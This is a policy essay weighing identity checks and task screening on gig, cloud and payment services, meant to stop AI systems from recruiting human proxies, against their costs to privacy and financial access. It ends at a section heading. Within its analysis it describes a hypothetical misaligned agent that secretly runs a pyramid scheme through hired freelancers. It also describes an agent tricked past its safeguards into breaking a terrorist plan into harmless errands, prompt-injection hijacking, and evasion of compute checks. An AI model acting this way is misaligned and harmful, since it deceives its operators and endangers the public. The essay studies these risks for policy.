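# Civil-liberties and financial-exclusion costs of checks aimed at people working for AI systems

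## The threat, the proposed checks and the people who would face them

An AI agent is a software system that works through a task on its own, often with no person watching, using whatever its user has given it, such as internet access or personal information. PBS gives roughly this explanation for a general audience. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that runs it and on whose behalf it acts. Agents can write code, send email and spend money. They cannot pick up a parcel or appear before a notary, but they can pay a person to do these things.

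People who work on AI safety have worried for some time that, as Semafor summarises it, an AI system with no body could still pose an existential threat by paying people to work for it. They often have in mind a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers and operators did not intend. One proposed defence is to tighten identity checks and screen tasks on the services such a system would need: gig platforms (websites and apps that match people with short paid jobs), payment systems, and cloud companies that rent out computers.

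Supporters think these checks are worth having. Opponents say the checks would take away too much of ordinary users' privacy and access, and they point to banking, where similar rules have applied for decades. A third group would check AI agents and their operators instead of the workers.

### Why an AI system might need people

AI agents most obviously need people for physical tasks. Y Combinator's *RentAHuman*, a profile of a start-up that lets agents hire people, lists jobs that agents still cannot do: recording household chores to train robots, photographing the inside of shops, picking up supplies and organising a local event. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, a legal analysis of agents that hire people, adds tasks that require human senses. For example, an agent can pay someone to report whether a meal smells bad before it goes out for delivery.

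A shop in San Francisco shows some less obvious gaps. Andon Labs, a company that tests how autonomous AI systems behave in real settings, signed a three-year lease on the space and turned it over to an agent named Luna. According to blooloop, the company gave Luna a corporate credit card, a phone number, email and a view through the security cameras. Luna posted job listings, held phone interviews and hired two full-time workers, though Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs is their formal employer. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* notes that Luna claimed to have signed the lease, but the law required a human notary. *On Running a Real Business*, a post on the shop's blog in the agent's voice, lists things Luna lacks, including a body and the ability to create accounts on some communication sites, even with permission.

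Accounts matter because an agent has no legal identity. When an agent posts a job and a person accepts it, the contract has to belong to the developer, the company that owns the account, or the platform. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a commentary by an Iranian lawyer, makes this point about employment, and it also applies to bank accounts. Krook observes that an agent can hire through ordinary gig platforms such as Fiverr or Upwork once its user provides card details or a login. But the user can inspect and cancel that card, so an agent working against its operator would have a use for a person with their own account.

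Some places admit only people, such as a meeting, a private building, or a counter where the clerk wants to see a face and a document.

### Who counts as an AI proxy

An AI proxy is a person who, knowingly or not, carries out a task for an AI system that is acting against the interests of its operators or the public. Proxies differ in what they know and whose plan they serve.

A knowing helper understands that the job is harmful and does it anyway, for money or because the system has talked them into it. Krook cites a British case as evidence that chatbots can at least encourage a crime. In 2021 a man told a companion chatbot that he planned to kill the Queen, the chatbot replied approvingly, and the judge later found that its words were part of the reason he went ahead. (The plan was the man's own, so he was nobody's proxy.)

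An unwitting helper does not know what the errand is for. The JURIST commentary describes a hypothetical AI agent told to find out everything about one person's daily routine. It asks one worker to confirm what time somebody leaves a building each morning, another to photograph a second address in the afternoon, and another to note which car stands outside a third address at night. None of the workers follows anyone, and none knows how the tasks fit together. English law calls a person used in this way an "innocent agent". Krook illustrates the term with the old case of Saunders and Archer, in which a man gave his wife a poisoned apple, she handed it to their child, and the child died. The court convicted the husband of murder but did not convict the wife. Workers who suspect something and choose not to ask are harder to classify, since the law can treat wilful ignorance as guilt.

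Other people work for a human criminal who uses AI. In Krook's example, a bank robber's agent hires people to rent a van, drive it somewhere and teach lock-picking. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, distinguish this case from that of a misaligned agent. They add a variant, which security researchers call prompt injection, in which an outsider hijacks someone else's agent by planting instructions in text that it reads. The people the criminal hires include some who know what the job is for and some who don't.

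All of these people look the same at sign-up. Each can have a real name, a genuine passport and a working bank account, and the unwitting helper has not yet seen the task that will make them a proxy. Workers, in turn, learn little about who is hiring them. Mehta and Deshkumar examined a sample of postings on one marketplace and found that workers had no reliable sign of whether a person or a program had posted the task.

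### RentAHuman, a working example

Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched that marketplace, RentAHuman, on 1 February 2026, after Liteplo had built it in about a day and a half. According to *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026), 130 people had offered their services by the next morning, and the total had passed 145,000 within about three days.

An operator connects an agent to the platform through a software interface. The agent can then search a directory of people by location, skill and hourly rate, and message a suitable person. If it finds no one, it posts a "bounty", a task with instructions and a price, and workers apply. The platform holds the payment in escrow. The worker uploads proof, typically a photograph with a time or location stamp, and the platform releases the money once the agent accepts the proof. Becher lists cryptocurrency,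 the payment company Stripe and platform credits as the means of payment. People can also post tasks themselves through a web page.

The jobs have mostly been small. Semafor mentions an offer of $30 an hour to count pigeons in Washington, and an agent that was helping to run a convention and paid someone to bring beer after it detected that supplies were low. The company also reports larger trials, including an AI-managed laundromat.

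It is unclear how far the agents act on their own. The Debrief's *Are AI Agents Hiring Humans to Do 'Meatspace' Tasks* reports that Chris Benner, who studies technological change at the University of California, Santa Cruz, thinks they mostly hire people on instructions from human operators, who also supply the money. It also cites the computer scientist Michael Wellman's remark that people can use AI to contract for services on any website, and that RentAHuman has only made this a little easier. If Wellman is right, checks on RentAHuman alone would not stop people from using AI to hire workers through other websites.

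RentAHuman advertises more than 787,000 profiles on its home page and lists over 100 countries, but far fewer people are active workers. In March 2026, when the site had about 590,000 sign-ups, Becher counted 11,300 open bounties, and Tani confirmed more than 5,500 finished jobs, or roughly one for every hundred people registered. Gadget Review's *Rent-a-Human*, written when the site claimed some 70,000 people, reported that only 13% had connected a digital wallet to receive payment. That figure is early and comes from a weaker source, but it also suggests that few of the people registered are active.

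### Checks on gig platforms

The term "checks" covers two different tools. An identity check establishes who somebody is before a firm serves or pays them. Task screening uses rules, models or human readers to examine the content of a job or order, and blocks or reports whatever looks dangerous.

To check a worker's identity, a gig platform would usually ask for a government document and perhaps a live photograph. Software would compare the face with the document and check the name against sanctions lists. The platform would then open the account, ask for more evidence or refuse. It would follow the same steps to check the person or company behind a task poster's account, and if an agent posts the task, the platform would have to ask who operates it.

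A task screen happens later, when the poster submits a description. The platform reviews it before any worker sees it, then approves it, returns it for changes or blocks it. A broader screen would compare tasks across posters and over time to find ones that only make sense together, which would require keeping records of what everyone asks for.

Some of these checks already exist. Toloka's *Guidelines for posting compliant tasks* require every new project on that data-labelling platform to pass moderation before work starts, which puts the burden on the poster. Taskrabbit's *Community Standards Policy* applies to both clients and workers. It bars people from requesting, offering or taking part in prohibited tasks, and allows the company to suspend or deactivate accounts. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Acceptable Use Policy* allows the company to block transactions or take other action on suspicion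 of misuse alone. Amazon closed that marketplace to new customers on 30 July 2026. Verification is optional on RentAHuman, where workers can pay $9.99 a month for a verified account and the site advises posters to look at a profile's verification before choosing. Mehta and Deshkumar found no content screening there in February 2026.

### Checks on cloud services

An AI system has to run on a computer, and a person could rent one for it. Checks on these rentals would apply to cloud customers, who may never have done gig work.

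*Governing Through the Cloud*, a 2024 analysis of compute providers as regulatory intermediaries, lists customer information that cloud companies already collect, including names, billing addresses, card data, internet addresses, access times and device identifiers. The companies mostly have no duty to verify this information, though the US Department of Commerce proposed one covering foreign customers in early 2024.

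The most detailed proposals borrow from finance. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, suggest that a provider first ask for a company's name and proof of incorporation, then for an outline of what it plans to do with the computing power. If the source of the company's funding is unclear, the provider would ask about that too, and the company could lose access. The provider would then monitor for sudden increases in computing or use that doesn't fit the stated purpose, and keep a record of the customers it served and those it turned away. This monitoring is the cloud equivalent of a task screen. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would add cross-checks against global watchlists. Both schemes are aimed at the few customers who rent computing on a very large scale.

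### Checks on payments, and the vocabulary of banking

Payment firms can check both the operator who pays for a task and the worker who receives the money. They learn the names, the amount, the date and the countries involved. They do not normally see what the task is, so they look for unusual payment patterns instead of screening tasks.

Of the three places, this one has the most developed checks. Stripe says Handshake AI, which pays people to train AI models, uses Stripe to verify workers' bank accounts automatically and handle the legal requirements of cross-border payments. According to the JURIST article, RentAHuman's payments run over ordinary card and bank-transfer networks, which would bring at least some of its workers under the same rules. Cryptocurrency payments can bypass banks.

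Anti-money-laundering (AML) laws require financial firms to identify their customers, watch transactions and report suspicions. The identification requirement is called know-your-customer (KYC), and the term in the cloud proposals comes from these laws.

Suppose a translator in Leeds opens a bank account. For the KYC check, the bank takes her passport and proof of address and asks what she will use the account for. Some months later she starts to receive many small payments from a foreign gig platform and sends part of the money to her brother abroad. The bank's software flags the pattern, and an employee who reviews it and cannot explain it files a suspicious activity report (SAR), a confidential report to the authorities about a customer's transactions. The bank does not tell her about the report. A few weeks later it writes to say that it is closing her account, without giving a reason.

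Critics call that last step debanking, which means closing or refusing a particular customer's account, often without explanation. If her money was legitimate, the alert was a false positive, in which a check flags a harmless person or transaction. If no other bank will take her, she faces financial exclusion, meaning she cannot get or keep access to ordinary accounts, payments or transfers.

In de-risking, by contrast, the bank stops serving everyone who earns money through foreign gig platforms, without examining the translator. *De-risking*, a notice from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, reports that some banks have dropped entire categories of customers in this way, and names money transmitters, charities and financial technology companies among the sectors hit hardest. Banks told the regulator that de-risking helps them meet their legal obligations. The regulator holds that risk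 varies within any category, and that banks should rarely need to turn a customer away solely because of anti-money-laundering requirements.

### What there is to weigh

Everyone who goes through a check loses some privacy, even those who pass easily. They hand over documents, face images and a record of their work or purchases, all of which somebody has to store.

Loss of anonymity is a narrower problem, but it can be much worse for the people it affects. A worker hiding from a violent former partner may be willing to show a platform that she is a real person but have good reason not to give it her name.

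Some people lose income because a check keeps them out before they have done anything. When the JURIST author tried to register from Iran, RentAHuman told him that bounties were not available in his country and cited no law. Others lose an account they already depend on, and perhaps the wages or savings in it, at least for a while.

Firms also have to spend money on staff and software for the checks, which cause delays. They can pass this spending on to customers through fees, or avoid it by turning away customers who bring in less than it costs to check them.

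## The case for screening: a modest cost against a severe harm

People who favour screening mostly accept that it has costs like these. They think the costs are small compared with what an AI system could do if it had people working for it. Their argument has four premises:

1. An AI system without a body needs people for some of the most harmful things it might try to do, so human help is a bottleneck.
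2. A bottleneck is a cheap place to defend, because a small number of firms control it.
3. Checks also catch ordinary fraud, so they do some good even if no AI system ever recruits anyone.
4. Institutions take years to build, so a society that waits for proof of the danger may have no defence when it comes.

If all four claims hold, platforms and governments should start modest checks now. The first three are empirical. The fourth is partly empirical, since history shows how long such institutions take to develop, but how much risk to accept in the meantime is a judgement.

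Few people have proposed checks aimed specifically at AI proxies, so the argument above combines the work of writers with different concerns. Some wrote about misaligned AI, but most were concerned with human criminals, Chinese access to American chips, or oversight of AI companies.

### Committing a crime through other people

Krook gives the fullest account of how an agent could use hired workers to commit a crime, covering both misaligned agents and criminal users. In his example of misalignment, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and leaves it alone. The agent decides to run a pyramid scheme and hires people on Fiverr to set up a company, arrange its finances and organise its meetings. Within weeks the scheme is running, and the user is shocked to discover it.

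In another example, a user tricks an agent into ignoring its safeguards and has it plan a terrorist attack. The agent splits the plan into errands: buying fertiliser, buying a backpack, renting storage space, finding the venue of a big sporting event and buying tickets to it. Each errand is legal and can be done by a different person. Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms* points out that even a freelancer who registers a shell company for an agent would pass a background check, because the work is lawful.

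These workers would probably have committed no crime. English law normally requires a guilty state of mind as well as a guilty act, and a person who assists a crime must at least know the essential facts that make it one. The worker who bought the backpack knows none of those facts, so a court would treat that worker as an innocent agent, like the wife in the poisoned-apple case, and look for whoever gave the instructions. Here the instructions came from software, which the law treats as property and cannot convict.

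In the pyramid-scheme example, the user did not intend a crime and the developer did not foresee one, so perhaps nobody is guilty. Krook calls this a responsibility gap, a term Andreas Matthias coined in 2004 for harm done by machines whose makers cannot predict or control them.

Krook measures the gap by asking whether the user, the agent, the developer and the worker would be liable in each of five scenarios, which gives 20 outcomes. In one, the user is clearly liable for deliberately ordering a crime. In ten, liability depends on what the person knew or intended, or on negligence. In the other nine, there is no liability. This count overstates the gap, because five of the nine concern the agent itself, which current law cannot convict. The scenarios that might leave no person to convict are a better guide. The clearest is the misaligned agent, where only the workers could be liable, and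 only if they knew what they were part of.

A supporter of screening could argue from here that if the law cannot punish anyone afterwards, it has to stop the task beforehand. Krook himself draws a different conclusion. His remedies are all rules about who is liable:

- **Users** would be strictly liable (liable without proof of fault) for risks that are common knowledge. One of his models is the British law that makes the keeper of a dangerous animal answer for the harm it does. Knowingly bypassing a model's safeguards would become an offence.
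- **Workers** would also be strictly liable for commonly known risks. He thinks courts may come to expect reasonable care from them, so that a worker who accepted a huge transfer of money from an agent without asking questions would be negligent.
- **Developers** would be liable as companies for a poor safety culture, and strictly liable for harm on the scale of a whole society.

He discusses making agents identify themselves and their owners before a platform lets them in, but he sees flaws in that idea. He does not propose identity checks on workers or task screening, though his rules might still lead to screening indirectly, because a worker who could be prosecuted for an errand would want the platform to review it first.

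### How much of a bottleneck people are

Mehta and Deshkumar write that criminals who needed accomplices used to have to find them on dark-web forums, in encrypted chats or in person, which limited how many they could recruit and how fast. A public marketplace that software can use directly removes most of that difficulty. Of the 303 RentAHuman tasks that Mehta and Deshkumar collected in February 2026, 99 came in through the software interfaces instead of the web page. The median price was $25 per worker, and a typical task drew 29 applications.

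Only 14 of the 303 tasks required somebody to be in a particular place. In several of the suspicious tasks, the poster wanted a person's identity instead. One poster offered $12 to $15 for a new email account, and another task offered $150 for a verified account on a financial platform. Having no legal identity may therefore be a bigger obstacle for an AI system than having no body. This supports identity checks, because they make verified accounts hard to get. Better robots would not remove that obstacle, but an AI system could still get around it by buying an account from anyone willing to sell theirs.

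There is very little evidence that misaligned agents are already hiring people. Mehta and Deshkumar found direct evidence of human fraudsters, but they describe misaligned agents as only "partially observed". Neither of their two examples shows an agent working against anyone. One is an account that appeared to belong to a coding assistant and was handing out software and design work. The other is an agent called Clawdia, which advertised for someone to meet a man at a door in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink. Krook quotes what looks like the same listing, and in his version the man is the agent's user.

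### Cloud companies as a cheap place to defend

Work on cloud computing has given the second premise the most attention. The proposal for AI-specific customer checks goes back to Egan and Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, though they credit others with earlier versions. Microsoft had already called for such checks, and in 2021 President Trump had ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify who opened accounts, to combat hacking.

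Egan and Heim were mainly worried about a gap in export controls. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the advanced chips used in AI, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips through the cloud. A bill in Congress would have banned such rentals. Egan and Heim thought that a ban would push customers towards providers in other countries and that checks would be more precise. Unlike a seller who has exported a chip, a cloud company can cut off the customer's access at any time.

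They also wanted the government to be able to see who was building the most capable models. Training these models takes enormous amounts of computing, so a list of the biggest computing customers would be a fairly good list of the leading developers.

In a footnote, Egan and Heim imagine a misaligned model that behaves like a computer worm and tries to get more computing power, perhaps to copy itself. They say providers should make sure that whoever rents computing power is a legitimate legal entity.

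Egan and Heim would require the full checks only above a threshold, measured in total computing operations. They suggest initially setting it at the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, two of the leading models of 2023. Providers bill by the hour for each chip, so they could work out a customer's total without looking at its code or data. Providers would set warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cut off any customer that reached it without completing the checks.

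Egan and Heim expected their scheme to cover only a handful of models at first, and more as training runs grew. Since GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million to train, they reasoned that any company working at that scale could afford the paperwork. In the same paper, they put the worldwide cost of financial-crime compliance at about $274 billion in 2022, so they had reason to keep their own scheme narrow.

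*Governing Through the Cloud*, which Heim and Egan wrote with six others, extends the idea by treating cloud companies as regulatory intermediaries, private firms that do part of a regulator's work. Airlines already do this when they keep passenger records, verify identities and refuse boarding. A cloud company would protect AI models from theft, keep records of customers' computing, verify who the customers are and broadly what they are doing, and cut off those who break the rules. This would be efficient because one provider serves many AI companies and there are far fewer large providers than banks. The proposal is again about leading AI developers, and it mentions an out-of-control AI system only as one example of something a provider might shut down.

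Later authors have put the same tool to other uses:

- *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* calls customer checks on computing "a natural extension" of their success in finance, and wants them as part of a system for pausing AI development.
- *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites Egan and Heim in a proposal for a treaty, under which cloud companies could refuse to serve unlicensed developers.
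- *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) would have providers report each customer's total computing twice a year, to the US export-control agency or to accredited auditors.
- *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is about people who would misuse AI, and compares the problem to that of companies that make DNA to order and screen customers to keep dangerous pathogens from them. It recommends identity checks as a way to let scientists keep using capabilities that might otherwise be closed to everyone.

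One of the better arguments for checks in general is that they leave people freer than a ban, which was the alternative in Congress. But they leave people less free than having no restriction at all. No one is proposing to ban gig work, so the argument does not apply very well to gig platforms.

The light burden of cloud checks doesn't carry over well to gig platforms either. Cloud checks impose little burden because the threshold exempts almost every customer. There is no obvious threshold for a $25 errand, so a gig platform would have to check everybody. *Governing Through the Cloud* acknowledges the risks of privacy loss and government overreach, but plays them down partly because the customers are large companies, which have fewer rights under data-protection law than individuals such as gig workers do.

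Even in the cloud, the threshold would probably miss a misaligned agent. Egan and Heim leave aside computing used to run finished models, and an agent would need far less computing to run a copy of itself than to train one. They do suggest lighter identity checks for all cloud customers, which might catch such an agent but would also apply to everyone else. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that a customer refused by one provider can split the work between several or go to another country.

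### Fraud, and the time it takes to build a system

The third premise is better supported. Mehta and Deshkumar found six kinds of abuse on RentAHuman, most of which can be explained without reference to AI. One poster wanted up to 100 workers to create email accounts in bulk. Another offered $60 an hour to someone who would attend job interviews and daily team meetings under another person's professional profile. Such work existed before AI agents. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research in which about 30% of the jobs on Freelancer.com involved some form of abuse. Seven simple rules would have flagged the abuse in their sample, though a careful poster could evade them.

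But this evidence supports screening tasks much more than it supports checking workers' identities. The rules use a posting's wording, its pay and the number of workers it asks for, and they don't require anyone to show identity documents. RentAHuman's "certified" badge appeared on several of the problem postings. Five other tasks paid people to register with cryptocurrency and financial platforms and pass those platforms' identity checks, so at least some posters will pay for a passed check.

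Mehta and Deshkumar's recommendations fit this pattern. They would limit how fast an account can post, hold risky tasks until a person approves them, screen content and tell workers whether software posted the job. For misaligned agents in particular, the software that connects an agent to the marketplace would block the agent from hiring for high-risk work without a person's approval.

The history of banking supports the fourth premise, that institutions take years to build. According to Egan and Heim, American regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, reporting rose sharply, and so did customers' efforts to avoid it. Cloud checks have also been slow. Three years passed between Trump's 2021 order and the Commerce Department's proposed rule.

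These delays are a good reason to start some of the work early, such as agreeing on what a platform should record and who may see it. They are a weaker reason to check everyone now, because a platform with the system ready could switch it on later, though that might be too late if there is little warning.

### The vulnerable-world argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives the most general defence of preventive surveillance. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed in their effects). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom hypothesises that at some level of technology, civilisation will almost certainly be destroyed in this way unless the world becomes much better at policing individuals and at getting states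 to cooperate.

One of Bostrom's examples is "easy nukes", a world in which anyone can make a nuclear weapon from glass, metal and batteries. Governments could not take such common materials out of circulation. Threats of punishment would stop most people, but he thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would want to cause mass destruction whatever the penalty. The remaining option is to watch everyone closely enough to stop anyone preparing an attack.

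He describes an extreme form of this. Everybody would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, AI software would analyse the recordings as they came in, and an officer would look at anything suspicious. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. The system would take many years to build, but there might be only days of warning before a disaster, so he considers building it in advance and leaving most of it switched off.

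Bostrom has serious reservations about this. He calls the standby version "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that having it would be a risk even if nobody intended to use it. He writes that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and deny people with unpopular beliefs the protection of anonymity. He claims only a pro tanto reason for it, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh, and he doesn't say whether they do. How strong that reason is depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true, and arguing for its truth is not a primary purpose of the paper, according to a passage quoted in Robin Hanson's blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Bostrom also told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance".

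He describes policing aimed at human beings and does not discuss AI systems that hire people. His argument is easy to extend to them, since a misaligned AI might be as indifferent to punishment as his one person in a million. But the argument depends on policing that almost never fails. If a single successful errand could cause a catastrophe, a modest check that stops some errands and misses others would give little protection. Modest checks make more sense against plans that need many people over a long time, because losing a few people, or having one report something odd, could spoil the plan.

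Bostrom recommends some smaller steps, such as stricter customer checks by companies that supply biology laboratories and background checks on staff in certain labs. He warns that such steps would cover only some of the dangers, and perhaps only for a time. They would affect a small group of people with access to unusually dangerous materials. In that respect they are closer to Egan and Heim's threshold than to an identity check on everyone who does odd jobs online.

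## The civil-liberties case against screening

An identity check on everyone who does odd jobs online would affect many people who aren't suspected of anything. Civil-liberties and financial-privacy writers have argued against such checks for more than fifty years, mostly in banking and more recently for phones. Their four main objections are that the checks search everyone to find a few, that some people need anonymity to stay safe, that private firms end up doing police work without the safeguards that bind the police, and that a tool built for one purpose gets used for others.

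### Searching everyone to find a few

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and allows a warrant only on "probable cause". Police ordinarily suspect something before they search, but under financial rules a bank monitors all its customers first and then reports whatever looks odd. That can include regular cash deposits, overseas transfers and purchases at gun shops, according to Johnson (2024), writing for the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm. Under federal law, a transaction can also be suspicious because the bank "knows of no reasonable explanation" for it. Many gig tasks would count as suspicious under that standard. For example, no platform could have explained the soft-drink delivery in Barcelona.

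*Modernizing the BSA for Financial Crime in the 21st Century* (Anthony, 2026), testimony to Congress by a researcher at the libertarian Cato Institute, estimates that the American system costs about $59 billion a year. Financial firms file 28.7 million reports on their customers, and the reports prompted 275 investigations by the tax authority's criminal division. The 275 figure understates what the reports achieve, because it covers only one agency and leaves out reports that helped a case already under way. Nobody outside government can produce a much better figure, however. In 2020 Congress ordered the authorities to publish how often the reports lead to arrests and convictions, but Anthony says they still haven't.

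Supporters of screening can answer that showing a passport is far less intrusive than having the police in the house, and that checking everybody at least avoids singling people out by race or neighbourhood. They can also argue that a platform that waits for suspicion will always act too late, because an unwitting AI proxy has done nothing suspicious before accepting the task. This second argument is good, but it supports task screening more than identity checks, because the unwitting proxy's documents are genuine.

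### What American law allows

American courts have mostly sided with the government on bank records. Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970 because some large banks had stopped photographing cheques and because Americans were using banks in countries with strict bank-secrecy laws to evade American law. The Act makes banks record who their customers are and keep copies of documents, including cheques above $100. It also makes them report certain transactions to the government, including cash transactions above $10,000. Congress said investigators would still need a subpoena or other legal process to see the stored records.

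A bank, a bankers' association, several depositors and the American Civil Liberties Union challenged the Bank Secrecy Act in court. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the Act by six votes to three. The majority reasoned that requiring a bank to keep records is not a search, because keeping a record discloses nothing to the government. It rejected the plaintiffs' argument that the Act turned banks into government agents, because a bank is a party to its customers' transactions and has its own stake in them. The cash reports covered only "abnormally large" transactions, and the Court held that the depositors had no standing to object to them because none claimed to have made such a transaction.

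Justice Powell joined the majority but warned that a significant extension of the reporting rules would raise difficult constitutional questions, because people's transactions reveal their associations and beliefs. Justice Douglas dissented, writing that if usefulness to investigators was enough to justify reporting, the government might as well collect reports from bookshops and hardware shops too. A screen for people buying fertiliser and a backpack would come close to the kind of reporting he warned about.

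*Shultz* left open what happens when investigators seek the stored records. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that question in *United States v. Miller* (1976), which the Mercatus Center's *Is the Bank Secrecy Act Vulnerable to Constitutional Challenge* summarises. Investigators subpoenaed Mitchell Miller's bank records after a tip about bootlegging and a fire that revealed a still in a warehouse he rented. The majority held that he had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the records, because he had voluntarily given the information to his bank and taken the risk that the bank would pass it on. Three years later the Court said the same about the phone numbers a person dials. Under this rule, which lawyers call the third-party doctrine, people who share information with a company generally lose their Fourth Amendment protection for it.

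Under *Shultz* and *United States v. Miller*, the government can make a bank create and keep a record, and the customer has no constitutional ground to object when the government collects it. Justice Brennan dissented in *Miller*, pointing out that California's highest court had reached the opposite result under almost identical words in the state constitution. Congress restored some protection in 1978 with the Right to Financial Privacy Act, but that law does not stop the reports that the Bank Secrecy Act requires.

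In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court refused for the first time to extend the doctrine. Police had obtained a robbery suspect's location records from phone companies without a warrant, and the Court held that this was a search. It reasoned that location records reveal far more than cheques, and that people do not really "share" them, since phones create them automatically and hardly anyone can live without one. The Court called its decision narrow and left *Miller* in place.

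The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) went further. Police investigating an armed robbery in Virginia used a warrant to make Google search for phones near the scene. Google supplied anonymous data on 19 users, which the police narrowed to nine and then to three, including Okello Chatrie. The Court held that obtaining even two hours of his location data was a search, although he had switched on the tracking feature himself. It reasoned that people do not give up their privacy by "doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result but asked why this data was not "truly shared" when bank records are. The majority repeated the view in *Carpenter* that bank records are different in kind.

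Nobody has yet tested these rulings on checks for AI proxies, but they suggest different answers for different records:

- Payment records remain unprotected. Accounting Today's *Constitutional challenges to IRS John Doe summonses for cryptocurrency exchanges* reports that courts have applied *Miller* to cryptocurrency exchanges as well. In one case the tax authority demanded information on 14,355 accounts at the exchange Coinbase without naming a suspect. Five states argued in a brief in *Harper v. O'Donnell* (2025) that *Miller* should not cover "suspect-less dragnet searches". According to the ABA Banking Journal (2025), the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, a year before *Chatrie*.
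- Gig records are a mixture. A worker's name and passport scan look much like the papers in *Miller*. If the platform's app also tracks the worker's phone from job to job, *Chatrie* probably protects that trail. Task descriptions and messages are harder to call. Pennsylvania's highest court held in 2025 that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches, as Fallon notes, and a court could treat a posted task the same way.
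- Cloud customers' files look fairly safe, because *Chatrie* compared location histories to the emails and photographs that people regard as their own even when a company stores them. Customers' names, addresses and payment details probably are not.

The Fourth Amendment limits only the government, so it does not stop a platform from deciding on its own to check workers and read their tasks.

Privacy writers therefore can't rely on current law, and many argue that the law is wrong. Wostbrock says in *Miller in a Cashless Society* that calling bank records "limited" depends on an outdated picture of how people pay. When most payments were in cash, a bank knew about rent and a few large bills. A card statement today can show where somebody ate, which doctor they saw and what they read. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) concludes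 that *Chatrie* casts serious doubt on the third-party doctrine for digital information, so *Miller* may be less secure than it was.

### The stricter European test

European courts put less weight on whether a person gave the information to a company. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, a law that limits privacy must genuinely serve a legitimate aim, go no further than necessary, and be proportionate to what it achieves.

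The EU's Court of Justice applied this test to bulk data retention in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014). An EU directive had required phone and internet companies to keep records of everyone's communications for six months to two years. The records showed who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. The court accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim and that the records could help. But it struck down the directive because the directive covered people with not even a remote link to serious crime. The directive also set no clear limits on who could see the data and did not require a court or independent body to approve access first.

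A task screen that stored everybody's requests would have much the same problem. An identity check might survive a legal challenge, because in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) the same court allowed governments to require general retention of users' civil identities, which it considered much less revealing than records of their communications. The EU also requires its banks to identify their customers. European law therefore gives privacy advocates a stronger argument against monitoring people's activity than against checking their identity.

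### People who need to stay anonymous

For some people, though, the identity check itself is the danger. Someone who has fled a violent partner may be earning money online because it leaves no trace at a local workplace. A sex worker whose legal name leaks may be stalked by a client or lose another job. An undocumented worker may have no document the platform accepts, or may fear where a copy will end up. That fear is plausible, since Anthony thinks American financial surveillance is now turning towards immigration.

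The best-documented cases involve dissidents. Russia's government has labelled the Anti-Corruption Foundation a terrorist organisation and its members extremists. According to Anthony, one of its employees, Anna Checkhovich, lost her bank account in the United States as a result. Félix Maradiaga, who organised peaceful protests in Nicaragua, also lost banking services and ended up on an international watch list. A gig platform that compared workers' names with such lists could act on the same accusations.

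Anthony also reports that American police officers have used official databases to stalk former partners, so survivors have reason to worry about officials with access to their data as well as hackers. Many of the cases he cites involve vehicle records or licence-plate cameras, and they don't show how often anyone misuses financial reports.

The best reply is that most of these people need to hide from someone in particular, usually not the platform. A platform could verify a worker's name and keep it from clients. Better still, it could accept a privacy-preserving credential, which proves digitally that the holder is, say, a unique person without revealing their name. This would help many survivors and sex workers, but it would help an undocumented worker less if the credential's issuer required a passport. It would also leave investigators with less information if a worker turned out to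 be a knowing helper, so a platform would have to decide whether to limit duplicate accounts or to be able to trace people afterwards.

### Whether people change what they do

Privacy writers say that surveillance also harms people who pass every check, because they start to avoid lawful activities that might look bad. Researchers call this a chilling effect. It is hard to measure because it consists of things people did not do, but researchers could compare behaviour before and after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance in June 2013.

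Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) tracked monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects over 32 months. Views fell by between 20% and 30% after the disclosures, depending on the method, and the long-term trend turned downwards. Less sensitive comparison articles did not show the same pattern. *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, by Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker, compared Google searches in several countries before and after the disclosures. Searches that people had rated as likely to get them into trouble with the government also fell, but only by a few per cent.

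Neither study randomly assigned who was exposed to surveillance. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 had also raised interest in terrorism shortly before the disclosures, so some of the fall in Wikipedia reading could be that interest fading. Still, both studies suggest that surveillance discourages lawful activity, including reading an encyclopedia.

Neither study measured gig workers or payments, and the effect on paid work could be larger or smaller. People who need the money may put up with a check that would stop them from casually reading an article. But a worker who could lose an income has more reason to avoid odd but harmless jobs, such as photographing a public building for an architecture student. A supporter of screening might welcome some of that caution, since it would also lead workers to refuse errands for a misaligned AI.

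### Firms doing police work

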